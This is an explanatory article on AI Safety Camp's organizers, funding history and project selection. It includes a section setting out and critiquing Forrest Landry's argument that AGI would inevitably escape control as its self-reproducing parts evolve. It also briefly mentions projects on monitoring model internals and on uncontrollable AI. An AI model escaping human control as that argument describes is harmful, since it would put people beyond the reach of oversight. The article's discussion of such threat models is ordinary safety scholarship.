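# The organizers of AI Safety Camp: who has run it, how they share the work, and how they choose projects

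## What AI Safety Camp is and who ran each edition

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a program in which small teams, mostly of people early in their careers, work part-time and online for about three months on projects meant to make artificial intelligence less dangerous. Volunteers started it in 2018 as a ten-day research retreat. It has since run eleven editions, the latest from January to April 2026. The field of AI safety grew out of the worry that very capable AI systems could escape human control or do harm on a large scale. Many participants do not yet work in the field and join to find out whether they could.

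### How a participant passes through the camp

People join the camp by joining a project, and each project starts with someone who wants to lead it. The organizers called for AISC11 project leads in early September 2025. In *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp*, they asked anyone proposing research to have previous research experience, which could be a year of doctoral study or an earlier AI Safety Camp. The organizers talk to everyone who applies to lead a project and help turn vague ideas into plans.

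The camp then posts the accepted plans on its website. AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* page listed 27 public projects from 1 November 2025, and applicants had until 23 November to apply, either to particular projects or to all of them with one general form. The project leads picked their teams by 21 December. The camp began with an opening weekend on 10 and 11 January, followed by fourteen weeks of work, at ten hours a week with a weekly team meeting, and final presentations at the end of April. Teams that get on well may continue for as long as they like. One team from AISC8 became AI Standards Lab, which helps write the technical standards behind the European Union's AI law.

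The projects vary. At AISC11, one team set out to test simple classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity for signs of trouble, another to simulate a market in permits for large training runs, and a third to start a YouTube channel about losing control of AI.

### Origin and change of format

The idea for the camp came from Linda Linsefors, who had a doctorate in theoretical physics and had been studying AI safety online for about a year. In November 2017 she went to a London conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, looking for people to do research with. She left with a vague plan to rent a venue and invite others to try research together. Tom McGrath, a mathematics PhD student at Imperial College, overheard her talking about it and wanted to explore it further. Later she met Remmelt Ellen, then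 operations manager of Effective Altruism Netherlands, and they set up a Facebook group and a form where people could register interest. Nandi Schoots, a data scientist trained in pure mathematics, and David Kristoffersson, a former project manager at Ericsson, soon found the group and joined the first call. The core team formed within a week. They were all volunteers and planned the camp from several countries over Facebook chat and video calls.

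When a critic later called Ellen the camp's founder, he answered that he was "at best a co-founder" and that the credit belonged to Linsefors. The organizers' 2018 account, written well before anyone disputed his leadership, supports his answer.

In their February 2018 proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp*, the organizers planned a small trial on Gran Canaria in April and a two-week main camp for about 20 researchers in the summer, probably in the UK. More people applied for the trial than its twelve-person apartment could hold, so the organizers booked a whole hostel in Las Palmas and ran the full camp there, three months early. According to AI Safety Camp's own statistics, 20 people attended in five teams and the camp cost €11,572. After preparing online for about six weeks, the teams worked together in person for most of ten days, with a day and a half off and a few sessions to help teams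 that were stuck. One team, which studied bounded rationality (how agents with limited time and computing power should decide), received funding from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to continue its work.

Most of the organizers were exhausted after the first camp and did not intend to lead another soon. Some of the participants and the Czech effective altruism association took over and held AISC2 near Prague that October. AISC3 followed in Madrid.

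The pandemic ended this pattern. The organizers of AISC4 had planned to hold it in Toronto but moved it online, which left them with almost $29,000 unspent. That money paid for AISC5, which they ran online over four months in early 2021. Later editions kept the long online format, except AISC7, a retreat near Prague in October 2022 for 11 invited people. Participants used to come up with projects together after joining the program, but since AISC8, project leads have brought the ideas and chosen their teams.

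Going online made the camp cheap and let it grow. Applications rose from 39 for AISC5 to 229 for AISC6, and 418 people applied to join teams at AISC10. The camp says AISC9 cost $160 to operate, all for one software subscription, excluding $93,600 in stipends for participants. However, when feedback forms asked participants how likely they were to ask someone outside their team for help, the average rating fell from 3.28 out of 5 at AISC4 to 2.50 at AISC9. The average for teammates fell only slightly, from 4.33 to 4.11. Only 19 people filled in the form at AISC4 and 44 at AISC9, but the scores are consistent with Linsefors's impression that contact between teams weakened after the camp stopped holding the retreat.

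### Organizers by edition

The table's entries for the first ten editions come from the camp's statistics document, which ends with AISC10. For AISC8 to AISC10, the figures in the last column are for team members, with project leads added separately. The AISC11 entry comes from the camp's website and fundraisers, and its last column gives the number of projects.

| Edition | Dates | Place | Organizers | Participants |
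|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | 12–22 April 2018 | Las Palmas, Gran Canaria | Nandi Schoots, Linda Linsefors, Tom McGrath, David Kristoffersson, Remmelt Ellen, Anne Wissemann | 20 |
| AISC2 | 4–14 October 2018 | Louti, near Prague | Johannes Heidecke, Jan Kulveit, Anne Wissemann, Jiří Nadvorník, Kristina Nemcova, Jessica Cooper (Ellen advising) | 27 |
| AISC3 | 26 April–5 May 2019 | Madrid | Remmelt Ellen, Tomáš Gavenčiak, Johannes Heidecke, Sabrina Kavanagh, David Lindner, Kristina Nemcova, Brandon Perry, Fabian Steuer | 28 |
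| AISC4 | 1–10 May 2020 | Online (planned for Toronto) | Cynthia Yoon, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Sebastian Kosch, JJ Hepburn, Andrew Player, Remmelt Ellen, Colin Bested | 24 |
| AISC5 | 23 January–30 May 2021 | Online | Remmelt Ellen, Rebecca Baron, Richard Möhn, Max Chiswick, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill | 22 |
| AISC6 | 15 January–5 June 2022 | Online | Remmelt Ellen, Kristi Uustalu, Adam Shimi, Sai Joseph | 45 |
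| AISC7 | 9–18 October 2022 | Louti, near Prague | Kristi Uustalu, Remmelt Ellen | 11 |
| AISC8 | 4 January–18 June 2023 | Online | Linda Linsefors, Kristi Uustalu, Remmelt Ellen | 65, plus 14 leads |
| AISC9 | 13 January–25 April 2024 | Online | Linda Linsefors, Remmelt Ellen | 122, plus 24 leads |
| AISC10 | 11 January–20 April 2025 | Online | Linda Linsefors, Remmelt Ellen, Robert Kralisch | 156, plus 31 leads |
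| AISC11 | 10 January–19 April 2026 | Online | Remmelt Ellen, Robert Kralisch | 27 projects |

Over the first ten editions, 29 people organized the camp, 22 of them only once. Ellen organized nine editions, Linsefors four (AISC1, 8, 9 and 10) and Kristi Uustalu three. Wissemann, Heidecke, Nemcova and Goldowsky-Dill each organized two. Ellen's count excludes AISC2, where he had an advisory role. Linsefors has also written that Ellen co-organized every edition except that one. AISC11 had no new organizers. It was Ellen's tenth edition as an organizer and Kralisch's second.

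By the end of AISC5 in 2021, 25 of the 29 organizers had already helped run at least one edition, and the next five editions added only Uustalu, Shimi, Joseph and Kralisch. The teams also shrank, from eight organizers at AISC3 to two or three from AISC7 on, while the camp grew more than fivefold between AISC3 and AISC10. Although AISC3 had the largest team, the organizers call it "probably our least well-organised edition" in a note to the statistics.

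Handovers in the early years depended on very few people. Wissemann stayed on from AISC1 to AISC2, and Heidecke and Nemcova from AISC2 to AISC3. Ellen was the only organizer who stayed between AISC3 and AISC4, and again between AISC5 and AISC6. If he had left at either point, no one on the next team would have run the camp before. Linsefors returned for AISC8, giving the camp a second experienced organizer for three editions. AISC8 was also Uustalu's last edition. The organizers wrote in their *Funding case* that in June 2023 the camp froze the salaries of three staff and its operations coordinator had to leave.

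### From participant to organizer

Many of the camp's new organizers were former participants. Of the eight people who ran AISC3, five had been participants in an earlier edition, and seven also counted as participants in AISC3 itself.

JJ Hepburn took the same route a year later. In a comment on the AISC11 fundraiser, Hepburn described being a participant at AISC3, then organizing AISC4, then working with Linsefors at AI Safety Support, an organization that grew out of conversations at the camp. Hepburn estimated having started full-time work in the field at least 18 months earlier because of the camp. Adam Shimi, who helped run AISC6, had been on an AISC4 team that studied what it means for an AI system to pursue a goal. AI Safety Camp's spreadsheet of project results lists that team among those whose members mostly kept working together after the camp.

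Kralisch came in through the newer format, leading a project at AISC8 on AI designs whose workings people could understand from the start. He appears among the organizers from AISC10. He had joined by 23 August 2024, more than four months before that camp opened, when he co-signed its call for project leads, *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp (Virtual Edition, 2025)* (Linsefors, Ellen and Kralisch, 2024).

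The organizers, a team of two or three, accept projects and sometimes lead their own. At AISC8, Linsefors led a review of neuroscience findings about human values, and Ellen led a project on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all human intellectual work, would be uncontrollable. At AISC11, Ellen led a writers' circle for critiques of AI companies.

### The current team and the twelfth edition

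AI Safety Camp named two coordinators in its funding case for AISC11. Ellen would look after the "Stop/Pause AI" projects, which aim to halt or slow AI development, and Kralisch would look after the conceptual and technical research. Kralisch was by then an independent researcher on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. Linsefors was tired of organizing and stayed on as an adviser.

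With $40,000, the two coordinators would host 25 projects, and with $70,000 they would host 35 and pay a third organizer to take her place. AISC11 almost certainly ran with two organizers, since the camp went on to list 27 projects, much closer to the smaller plan, and no third name appears in its later appeals.

The camp began raising money for AISC12 while AISC11 was still under way, and an appeal appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong on 9 March 2026. Ellen, who posts there as Remmelt, describes himself on his profile as research coordinator of the Stop/Pause area. The appeal again lists two contacts, Kralisch for research at the program and Ellen for Stop/Pause AI. On Manifund, a website where projects raise money in public, AI Safety Camp asked for up to $126,000 for organizers' salaries and project support, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. With $180,000,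 it could plan further ahead and would look for another organizer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that has long supported AI safety work, was matching donations until the end of March.

In the appeal, the organizers also say they want to examine the assumptions behind research proposals more rigorously when people apply, and to help start projects in areas they consider neglected, above all slowing down AI development. They give no dates. For AISC11, they invited project leads in September and published the list of projects by early November, but nothing similar seems to have appeared for AISC12 by early December 2026. A twelfth edition may still happen, but if it starts in January as usual, the organizers have very little time left to recruit for it.

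## How the organizers divide the work and keep the camp going

An edition takes about nine months, and the organizers do much of their work before the teams start. For AISC10, they began planning in August and spent October helping would-be project leads improve their proposals. The teams started in January.

Reviewing proposals limits the camp's size more than any other job. Every would-be lead gets individual feedback, which Linsefors has called the biggest bottleneck, and in 2024 she asked for volunteers to help with it. In their *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp*, the organizers of AISC11 promised at least one call to everyone who applied by 28 September. The organizer whose ideas best matched the applicant's would then help develop the plan, mainly by commenting on the document, and would ask former project leads and a few other trusted people to comment too. Applicants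 had until 19 October to revise their plans. The organizers judged only the revised version, so they could spend a lot of time on a proposal and still reject it.

The organizers spend much less time recruiting team members than they used to. As Linsefors explained in *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* (2025), they publish all the accepted plans together, which attracts more attention than any project could alone, and the leads select the team members. For AISC10, the leads accepted 192 of about 420 applicants. The organizers emailed everyone else and offered to introduce applicants to others who lived nearby.

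The organizers also handle operations, which includes the messages, scheduling and practical arrangements that keep the teams going. They say general communications and logistics take up more than half of their time. The last job is fundraising, which Ellen has mostly handled.

### The volunteer teams

The first five editions had teams of five to eight organizers, and at the start each volunteer took charge of one area. According to the 2018 account that Linsefors co-wrote, Tom McGrath prepared the research teams, Ellen handled meetings and logistics, Nandi Schoots led the interviews and the program, and David Kristoffersson was the "international connector". People outside this core took on smaller jobs: Karol Kubicki did most of the work to arrange the venue on Gran Canaria, Markus Salmela helped with interviews, and Anne Wissemann and Ben Sancetta, both experienced workshop mentors, looked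 after participants who had trouble with their work or their team. Donors had given about €13,600, and Effective Altruism Netherlands, where Ellen worked, managed the money in its bank account.

Selection took far more work than it does now. The organizers invited all 32 applicants to an interview and accepted 25, on condition that each found a team. They then asked everyone for their preferred topics and held calls to form teams around the popular ones, so they were choosing people, topics and teams at the same time. The camp kept a version of this process until AISC5. Linsefors later called it "kind of a mess", because it sometimes put people together who only superficially wanted the same thing.

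The volunteers quickly decided what to do next and who would do it. They had three months less than planned, and they admitted to rushing out documents and spending too little time comparing venues. Ellen has since called AISC3 and AISC4 the lowest-quality editions. He was burned out during AISC3, and the pandemic forced AISC4 online at short notice. In a comment on the AISC11 fundraiser, he added that both editions ran on very little money, and that organizers can plan better and commit fully only when they know the next edition has funding.

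### Paid staff and an operations coordinator

The camp began to receive larger grants in 2021, when the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supports work on risks to humanity's future, gave it $85,000. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp* page, the camp had received $290,000 from the Future Fund, $180,000 from Effective Altruism Funds (which includes the LTFF) and $130,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The Future Fund was the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, so nearly half of the $600,000 total depended on one company.

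This money let the camp employ a small staff instead of a large group of volunteers. Around AISC6 to AISC8 it had two to four organizers. Ellen was program coordinator, and by 2023 the camp had three people on salary, including an operations coordinator. The operations coordinator was probably Kristi Uustalu, the only one of AISC8's three organizers who did not run AISC9.

The organizers also changed how teams formed. At AISC6, established researchers proposed the problems and mentored the teams, the only time the camp has relied on mentors. While that edition was under way, Ellen reported that about three mentors were slightly negative about it and three others were somewhat to very positive. When the camp switched to project leads at AISC8, the leads took over choosing team members. In their *Funding case*, the organizers called team applications the most time-intensive part of running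 the camp. Reviewers had often been unsure whether an applicant had the skills a particular project needed, whereas project leads usually knew whom they wanted. Handing over this job is the main reason a smaller group of organizers could run a much larger camp.

### The break of 2023

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. People who had received its money faced possible clawback claims, in which a bankrupt company's administrators demand the return of payments it made before it failed. The camp froze $255,000 to cover such claims. If all of this came from the Future Fund, it was nearly nine-tenths of what the fund had given the camp.

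In June 2023 the camp also froze a year's worth of salary for its three staff. The operations coordinator had to leave, and Linsefors and Ellen decided to run one more edition, AISC9, as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from SFF, but it was for stipends, so they could pay participants but not themselves. AISC9 was the largest edition to that date. The organizers counted 159 participants just after it ended, while the camp's statistics list 146. Ellen later confirmed in a comment on the funding case that the two had received no income for AISC9, and said back pay would be reasonable.

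Because the organizers were unpaid volunteers, they also settled for a good-enough review of proposals. They had wanted to question prospective leads more closely about the assumptions behind their plans.

In early 2024, during AISC9, they announced they would not run a tenth edition without funding. Their Manifund fundraiser nearly failed, and Ellen later recalled that they had to ask Manifund's staff for two more weeks to reach the minimum. It eventually raised $65,500, just enough to pay the two of them for another camp.

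### What two or three organizers cost

In the same funding case, the organizers set out two budgets for an online camp, both at $7,000 per person per month.

| | Two organizers | Three organizers |
|---|---|---|
| Paid months per person | 4 | 6 |
| Salaries | $56,000 | $126,000 |
| Software and similar costs | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Participants' stipends | none | $185,000 |
| Total | $58,000 | $313,000 |

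With $58,000, the organizers would do the minimum needed to start the projects. They would not support the teams continuously after that, and would have no time to evaluate the camp or improve the next one. The larger budget would pay for that work and relieve Linsefors and Ellen, who were researchers themselves and said they were "a little worn out from running operations".

Adding a third person accounts for $28,000 of the difference in salaries, bringing the total for four months to $84,000. The other $42,000 would pay all three for two more months. Much of the extra support would therefore come from giving everyone more paid time, which the camp could also do with two organizers.

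### One stream each, shared operations

Since AISC9, each organizer has overseen a stream, a group of projects in an area they know, and can accept projects for it alone. At AISC9, Ellen coordinated projects on not building uncontrollable AI, the stream now called Stop/Pause AI, and Linsefors coordinated "everything else". Once one organizer accepts a project, all of them support it. Linsefors says that Ellen handles only logistics for projects outside his stream, and that all the organizers are only lightly involved in a project once its lead has taken over.

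This arrangement suits a very small team because nobody has to read every proposal and the organizers do not need to agree on each one. It also makes each organizer harder to replace, because a successor must both help run the camp and know the stream's research well enough to improve other people's plans.

### Dependence on one long-term organizer

In January 2025, while the camp was raising money for AISC11, Linsefors argued that it needs at least one person committed to running it for the long term. Ellen had filled that role since the start, she wrote, keeping the camp going while others came and went. Without someone like this, she estimated, the camp would have roughly a 50% chance of ending each year because there would be no team to run it.

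If the camp had a 50% chance of surviving each year, it would have a 12.5% chance of surviving three years.

Linsefors's estimate can't be checked against the camp's history, because Ellen has organized or advised every edition. The result is also sensitive to the yearly figure. If the chance of ending were 25% a year, the camp would have a 42% chance of lasting three years. Linsefors also had a reason to stress how much the camp owed Ellen, since she describes him as a friend and was defending him while others questioned his role. Still, the two early handovers that depended on him alone support her main point, even if the true risk is lower than she thinks.

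The camp also depended on Ellen for fundraising. Linsefors does not write grant applications, so Ellen did all the fundraising while the two of them ran the camp alone. That division may not have been strict, since Ellen mentioned in 2024 that Linsefors was working on an application to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. In January 2025 Ellen was still doing most of the fundraising, because Kralisch was new. If Ellen had left then, the camp would have lost both its most experienced organizer and its main fundraiser.

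The organizers worried that if a funding gap forced them into other jobs, someone would later have to rebuild the camp from scratch, which they thought would cost more than keeping it going. They therefore offered donors a fallback for AISC11. A donation total of $15,000, added to about $21,000 left over from earlier camps, would pay Ellen and Kralisch $18,000 each. They would support ten projects instead of running a full edition, and would remain available for a later one.

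### The handover from Linsefors to Kralisch

Kralisch joined for AISC10 and worked with Linsefors and Ellen for one edition before Linsefors left. He took over most of her stream. On his LessWrong profile, Kralisch describes himself as a research coordinator who evaluates and supports projects in technical safety research and "conceptually sound approaches to AI Alignment". His background is in cognitive science, and he also does his own theoretical work on alignment.

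Before AISC10 had finished, Linsefors announced that she would not organize another camp. She wrote that she gets restless when she runs the same event too many times and that she wanted to do other things. Austin Chen, who gave $1,000 to the AISC11 fundraiser, cited her departure as one of his reasons for not giving more. He wondered whether a lack of money was causing organizers to leave, and whether the lack of organizers was in turn making funders hold back. Linsefors replied that she was tired of organizing, that this was normal for her, and that nothing was wrong with the camp.

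She vouched for Kralisch as a good replacement, but thought it was too early to say whether he could also take over Ellen's role as the long-term organizer. She also warned that a camp of that size needed three organizers, so it would still be one short if Kralisch replaced her.

### The search for a third organizer

Under the $70,000 plan in the AISC11 fundraiser, the camp would have taken on a third organizer for a trial, to help Kralisch evaluate technical proposals and to help run events. The fundraiser raised $45,115, enough only for the $40,000 plan. Under that plan, Ellen and Kralisch would each receive $30,500, partly from the leftover money.

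Kralisch evaluated 31 proposals for AISC11 and accepted 19, while the number of Stop/Pause projects under Ellen doubled to ten. In another donation drive before the camp opened, AI Safety Camp told donors that it was "missing someone like Linda". It would start recruiting if its fund for helping new projects get started, which would pay future salaries, received more than $40,000. The drive raised $20,000, of which two donors gave $15,000 for Stop/Pause projects and another gave $5,000 without conditions. Nobody gave specifically to the fund that would pay for a new organizer.

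For AISC12, AI Safety Camp needed the full $180,000 to add a third organizer, much more than before. Part of the increase probably reflects better pay and more support for projects. Suppose AISC12 hosted 27 projects, as AISC11 did, and each used the full $1,000 available for tools and computing. That would leave about $99,000 of the $126,000 for basic costs, or nearly $50,000 for each of the two current organizers. As of early December 2026, the camp does not seem to have announced a third organizer.

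## How the organizers' views shape which projects are accepted

### Who has chosen the topics

At the first camp, the participants chose the topics. Many already knew the field well, and they submitted proposals and formed teams around the ones they liked. Later camps admitted people who had spent less time thinking about what to work on, Ellen wrote in a comment on *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, a 2022 post by an alignment researcher who had interviewed participants and mentors. She said the organizers gave teams a list of willing mentors to contact once they had settled on a topic, but at most a few teams per camp found a suitable mentor.

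Mentors picked the problems at AISC6, and the post's author suspected that the organizers wanted to help people who would otherwise choose poor projects and run into trouble. But Ellen reported that half or more of the teams ended up exploring angles their mentors had not planned.

For AISC7, the organizers planned about six small research groups, in which experienced past participants and reviewers would invite independent researchers to work on a neglected area. They ended up with three groups. One AISC7 project, on why AGI would be inherently unsafe, later received $305,000 from SFF.

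Since AISC8, when project leads began proposing the topics, the organizers have influenced the program mainly by helping applicants revise their plans and by deciding which plans to accept. They also suggest ideas. In its call for AISC10, AI Safety Camp referred applicants interested in stopping harmful AI to Ellen and linked to some ideas for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its answers. It had no recommendations for other kinds of projects.

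### From proposal to decision

Applicants describe their project in a template. AI Safety Camp accepts unfinished drafts and recommends letting anyone with the link comment on them, so that the organizers can show them to trusted advisers. People could submit any number of proposals for AISC10 but at most two for AISC11, and nobody can lead more than one project. The idea does not have to be original, as long as the applicant understands it and cites its source.

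After the best-matched organizer has given feedback and the applicant has revised the plan, the organizers judge it on four criteria, which AI Safety Camp kept the same for AISC10 and AISC11:

- Theory of change: how the project would make the world safer from AI if it succeeded.
- Plan and fit: whether a remote team could do the work in three months. Applicants with very ambitious projects can pick a smaller goal for the camp.
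- Downside risk: what harm the project could do, and how the applicant would limit it. The most common risk is speeding up AI capabilities, and the organizers reject any project they expect to advance capabilities more than safety.
- The project lead: whether the applicant has the skills, commitment and time to avoid letting a team down.

Joel Christoph's AISC11 project on permits for large training runs is an example of what the organizers accept. In the summary AI Safety Camp published, Christoph argued that better-designed permit markets would make limits on computing power easier to enforce and so reduce the pressure to build unsafe systems. The team planned to produce a simulation, a short paper and a checklist for regulators, and to do no work on capabilities.

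For AISC11, the organizers added a separate requirement for leads of projects that aim to stop harmful AI. For example, someone who wants to organize tech workers must have done that kind of organizing before or have a solid plan to recruit teammates who have. The AISC10 call had asked every lead for research experience, which is a poor test of whether someone can run a campaign.

AI Safety Camp accepts every project that meets a minimum standard, rather than filling a fixed number of places, Linsefors explained in a comment on the AISC11 fundraiser. The organizers may accept a project they do not consider a priority if the lead uses their feedback to improve it. They can do this only while they have time for everyone, and they said in the same fundraiser that the number of projects they would host depended on how much they raised.

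### One organizer's approval is enough

Linsefors says the organizers agreed to let each of them accept projects alone because they value a diverse program, even though they do not all like every project the others accept.

An applicant therefore has to convince only one organizer, usually the one most sympathetic to the idea. If every project needed unanimous approval, Ellen could block alignment research that he considers hopeless, and a colleague who disliked activism could block his projects. Because nobody has a veto, an organizer with unusual views broadens the program.

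As a result, the camp hosts projects whose premises contradict each other. At AISC11, the activist group Stop AI looked for people to campaign for a permanent global ban on superintelligence, arguing that nobody could control it forever. Jobst Heitzig's project set out to design AGI agents that would be inherently safer by trying to increase human power instead of maximizing some measure of a good outcome. AI Safety Camp tells applicants on its website that the projects rest on different assumptions and encourages them to decide for themselves which they believe in.

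The range of projects also depends on who is organizing. Linsefors was no longer choosing projects at AISC11, so an idea that only Linsefors would have found promising would not have been accepted.

### What each organizer looks for

Linsefors thinks that alignment is probably technically possible and that researchers need more time to solve it. She has tried many approaches and changed her mind often, which has left her uncertain about which one is right. She also thinks there is a significant chance that the solution is something nobody has thought of yet, and that people will find it only by following their own ideas. In 2024 she described her approach as "lets try everything". She accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a theory of change that made sense under consistent assumptions, and no large downside.

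She wrote then that she filtered hard only for whether the lead had really thought about AI risk and about why the plan could make a difference. She discussed this with every lead in her stream. In her later comment on the AISC11 fundraiser, she said the organizers were strictest about harm. Together, her statements suggest that a proposal could be weak in other ways and still get in.

Linsefors also supports projects to slow AI down, and it was her idea to list them first on the camp's website. She disagrees with Ellen about whether it is worth trying to solve alignment at the same time.

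Ellen describes his technical research as clarifying why the problem of controlling AGI would be unsolvable. He accepts only projects that aim to stop or pause AI, and he wants them to have a clear scope and to take other communities' concerns about AI into account. Before AISC10, he listed the kinds of work he hoped for:

- research into neglected reasons for restricting AI
- engineering that demonstrates how current models are already unsafe, or that defines the limited uses for which a model could be safe
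- outreach to specific groups of people with a stake in AI
- action that exposes mass violations of a civil right and offers legal ways to restrict AI companies.

People do not have to share Ellen's view of AGI to join his stream. He has argued that slowing AI makes sense even for those who expect someone to solve alignment eventually, because it gives researchers more time. He is warier of projects that assume it will be simple to make large machine learning systems safe. He told donors to AI Safety Camp that if alumni promoted solutions based on that assumption, companies could use them for "safety-washing", making dangerous systems look safe. That worry could be a reason to reject a lot of technical research, but Ellen cannot block projects in another organizer's stream.

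Kralisch has written much less about how he selects projects. On his Manifund profile, he lists two main research interests. One is simulator theory, which treats a language model as a simulator of many possible characters rather than a single agent. The other is AI designs that are flexible but easier for people to interpret, with a strong basis in agent foundations, the theoretical study of how agents reason and pursue goals. He says he has engaged thoroughly with the thinking of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects aligning superintelligent AI to be very hard. He also supports informing the public about AI risks through outreach.

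Kralisch's interests are closer to Linsefors's than to Ellen's, since he works on alignment himself. AISC10 had one project on simulator theory and three on agent foundations. But the camp does not publish which organizer accepted which project, and applicants might have proposed these even if he had not been an organizer.

AI Safety Camp plans to check research assumptions more strictly for AISC12. Kralisch shares this idea with Linsefors and Ellen, who already wanted something similar at AISC9. Until now, a theory of change has had to make sense under reasonable assumptions, whether or not the organizers shared them. If the organizers began rejecting projects because they thought the assumptions were wrong, their own views would matter much more. But they may intend something milder. In its donation drive before AISC11, AI Safety Camp wrote of guiding applicants to examine their core assumptions,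 which sounds more like coaching than a higher bar.

### The uncontrollability argument

Ellen's view of AGI rests on an argument by Forrest Landry, an independent thinker whose work SFF has funded. In Ellen's comments and posts, it goes roughly like this:

1. To become more intelligent, in the sense of being better at transforming patterns in data, a system needs more components that process information.
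2. The components can interact with each other and with their surroundings, and the number of ways they can do so grows faster than the number of components.
3. A control system, even one built into the AI, can detect, model, evaluate and correct only some of the resulting effects. As the AI grows, more and more of them escape control.
4. An autonomous system that reprograms and reproduces its own parts is subject to evolution. Parts whose effects help them survive and spread become more common, including when the control system misses those effects.
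5. Over time, this process changes the environment in ways that the machinery needs for its own preservation and that are deadly to people.

The second step is plausible because doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, from 4,950 among 100 components to 19,900 among 200. But the conclusion does not follow from this alone, because a controller does not have to model every effect if it can keep the dangerous ones within limits. For example, a safety valve stops a boiler from exploding without tracking how the steam moves. For the conclusion to hold, evolution must also produce dangerous effects that the controller cannot catch in time.

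Lucius Bushnaq, an AISC6 participant who later did interpretability research, discussed the argument with Ellen and Landry during that camp. By Ellen's account, Bushnaq objected that a superintelligent AI would be powerful enough to control any of its effects that evolution could select for. If so, it could prevent harmful changes among its parts before they spread. Bushnaq later wrote that he had not found Landry's arguments at all convincing and had been unable to get his reasons across to Ellen. His objection is known mainly from Ellen's summary, which may not represent it fairly.

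Ellen replied that extra power does not solve the problem, because a more intelligent system has more components and therefore even more interactions to control. He said it would have to cancel out evolution across all its parts, or at least every process that could build up to something lethal. He gave a similar answer to Quintin Pope, another participant in the debate, saying that Pope's counterarguments depended on treating AGI as a set of internal agents that someone could keep track of.

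The disagreement is about whether a controller can recognize the dangerous effects early enough. If it can, it may be able to stop them even if it misses most other effects. But if many small changes that each look harmless can add up to lethal harm, Bushnaq's objection is much weaker. Ellen's comparison of the number of possible effects with the number a controller can handle does not settle this question.

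At AISC10, Ellen led a project to put part of the argument into mathematics, focusing on the "hashiness model", Landry's toy model meant to show how control falls behind as a system grows. According to AI Safety Camp's project list, team members could try to prove that AGI is uncontainable, or help Anders Sandberg, a former co-author of Landry's, find proof methods and check the mathematics. When the project began in January 2025, Ellen still described the mathematical version as yet to come.

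Linsefors wrote in 2024 that she was still trying to understand exactly why Ellen believes alignment is impossible, but that his exact reasons were not very important for the camp. His view affects selection because he wants only projects that aim to stop AI, which people can also support for other reasons.

### Acceptance rates

AI Safety Camp publishes how many people applied to lead projects and how many it admitted. For AISC11, the only comparable figures are the numbers of proposals that Kralisch evaluated and accepted.

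| Edition | Applied | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISC8 | 22 | 14 | 64% |
| AISC9 | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| AISC10 | 51 | 31 | 61% |
| AISC11, Kralisch only | 31 | 19 | 61% |

The AISC9 figures do not match what the organizers wrote at the time. In the funding case for AISC10, they reported rejecting a third of the proposals in Ellen's stream and a fifth of those in Linsefors's. That would put the overall rejection rate between 20% and 33%, but the AISC9 figures imply 40%.

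The statistics probably leave out accepted projects that were later cancelled. The organizers opened applications for 29 projects, and a note in the statistics mentions five cancellations, which leaves exactly 24. If they accepted 29 of 40 proposals, they rejected 27.5%, which is within the expected range. The acceptance rates for the other editions may be slightly too low for the same reason.

Ellen's higher rejection rate is not good evidence that he was stricter. He rejected a third of the proposals and had four projects at AISC9, so he probably turned down two out of six. With one fewer bad proposal, he would have turned down one out of five, the same rate as Linsefors.

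In January 2025, Linsefors wrote that Ellen had not yet accepted any project she would have rejected. By then he had run a separate stream for two editions, with about nine projects across both. She had organized both editions with him and knew the projects well, so her statement is good evidence that they met the camp's usual standard. It is weaker evidence that his views did not affect the program, because she accepted most projects with a sensible theory of change and favored slowing AI down, so she was unlikely to object to his choices. She also wrote this before AISC11, when his stream doubled in size and she was no longer an organizer.

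### The mix of projects

The share of projects aimed at stopping or slowing AI has grown, but how much depends on what counts.

| Edition | Projects listed | Stop/Pause AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISC9 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| AISC10 | 32 | 5 | 16% |
| AISC11, narrow count | 27 | 5 | 19% |
| AISC11, broad count | 27 | 10 | 37% |

The narrow count for AISC11 includes only the projects grouped under the aim of not building what people cannot control. The broad count adds five projects on how the public, consumers and regulators can influence the way companies build and use AI. The broad count matches the ten Stop/Pause projects that the camp attributed to Ellen, so he probably oversaw both groups. Several projects in the second group would not directly stop AI, including a study of the emotional risks of chatbots and therapy apps and Christoph's simulation of permit markets.

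Most projects still belong to other areas. At AISC10, six projects evaluated risks from AI, five tried to train aligned or helpful systems, four were on mechanistic interpretability, three were on agent foundations, three were on preventing misuse, and six were under "other". The 17 remaining projects at AISC11 included five on understanding risks, five on improving the design and use of language models, and four on formalizing concepts important to alignment.

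On the broad count, projects outside Stop/Pause fell from 27 at AISC10 to 17 at AISC11. Kralisch accepted about the same share of proposals as earlier organizers had, so he does not seem to have been stricter and probably had fewer proposals to choose from. One possible reason is that leads could apply for a $1,500 stipend at AISC10, but AI Safety Camp had no funds for stipends when it invited leads for AISC11.

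Ellen probably influences the mix of projects more by finding them than by rejecting them. In its December 2023 funding case, AI Safety Camp hoped to expand from four projects on restricting AI to 15 at the next edition, and said Ellen's connections would make this possible. AISC10 had only five, and two of those were the only projects on the list that still needed a lead when the camp invited people to join teams. Ellen's stream therefore seems to have had more ideas than people ready to lead them, at least until AISC11.

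Organizers have also brought in their own ideas by leading projects. Ellen's projects at AISC8 and AISC10 both explored whether people could control AGI. The AISC10 project was listed under evaluating risks, so the count of Stop/Pause projects slightly understates how much of the program reflected his views. His AISC11 project was a writers' circle, open to people with some writing experience who checked their facts and were concerned about the harms of commercial AI. It did not depend on the argument that AGI can't be controlled. Kralisch led no project at either edition he helped organize. AI Safety Camp does not seem to have published a rule about who judges an organizer's own proposal. Since one approval is enough, an organizer could in principle accept their own proposal alone.

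## The dispute over Remmelt Ellen's leadership and the camp's funding

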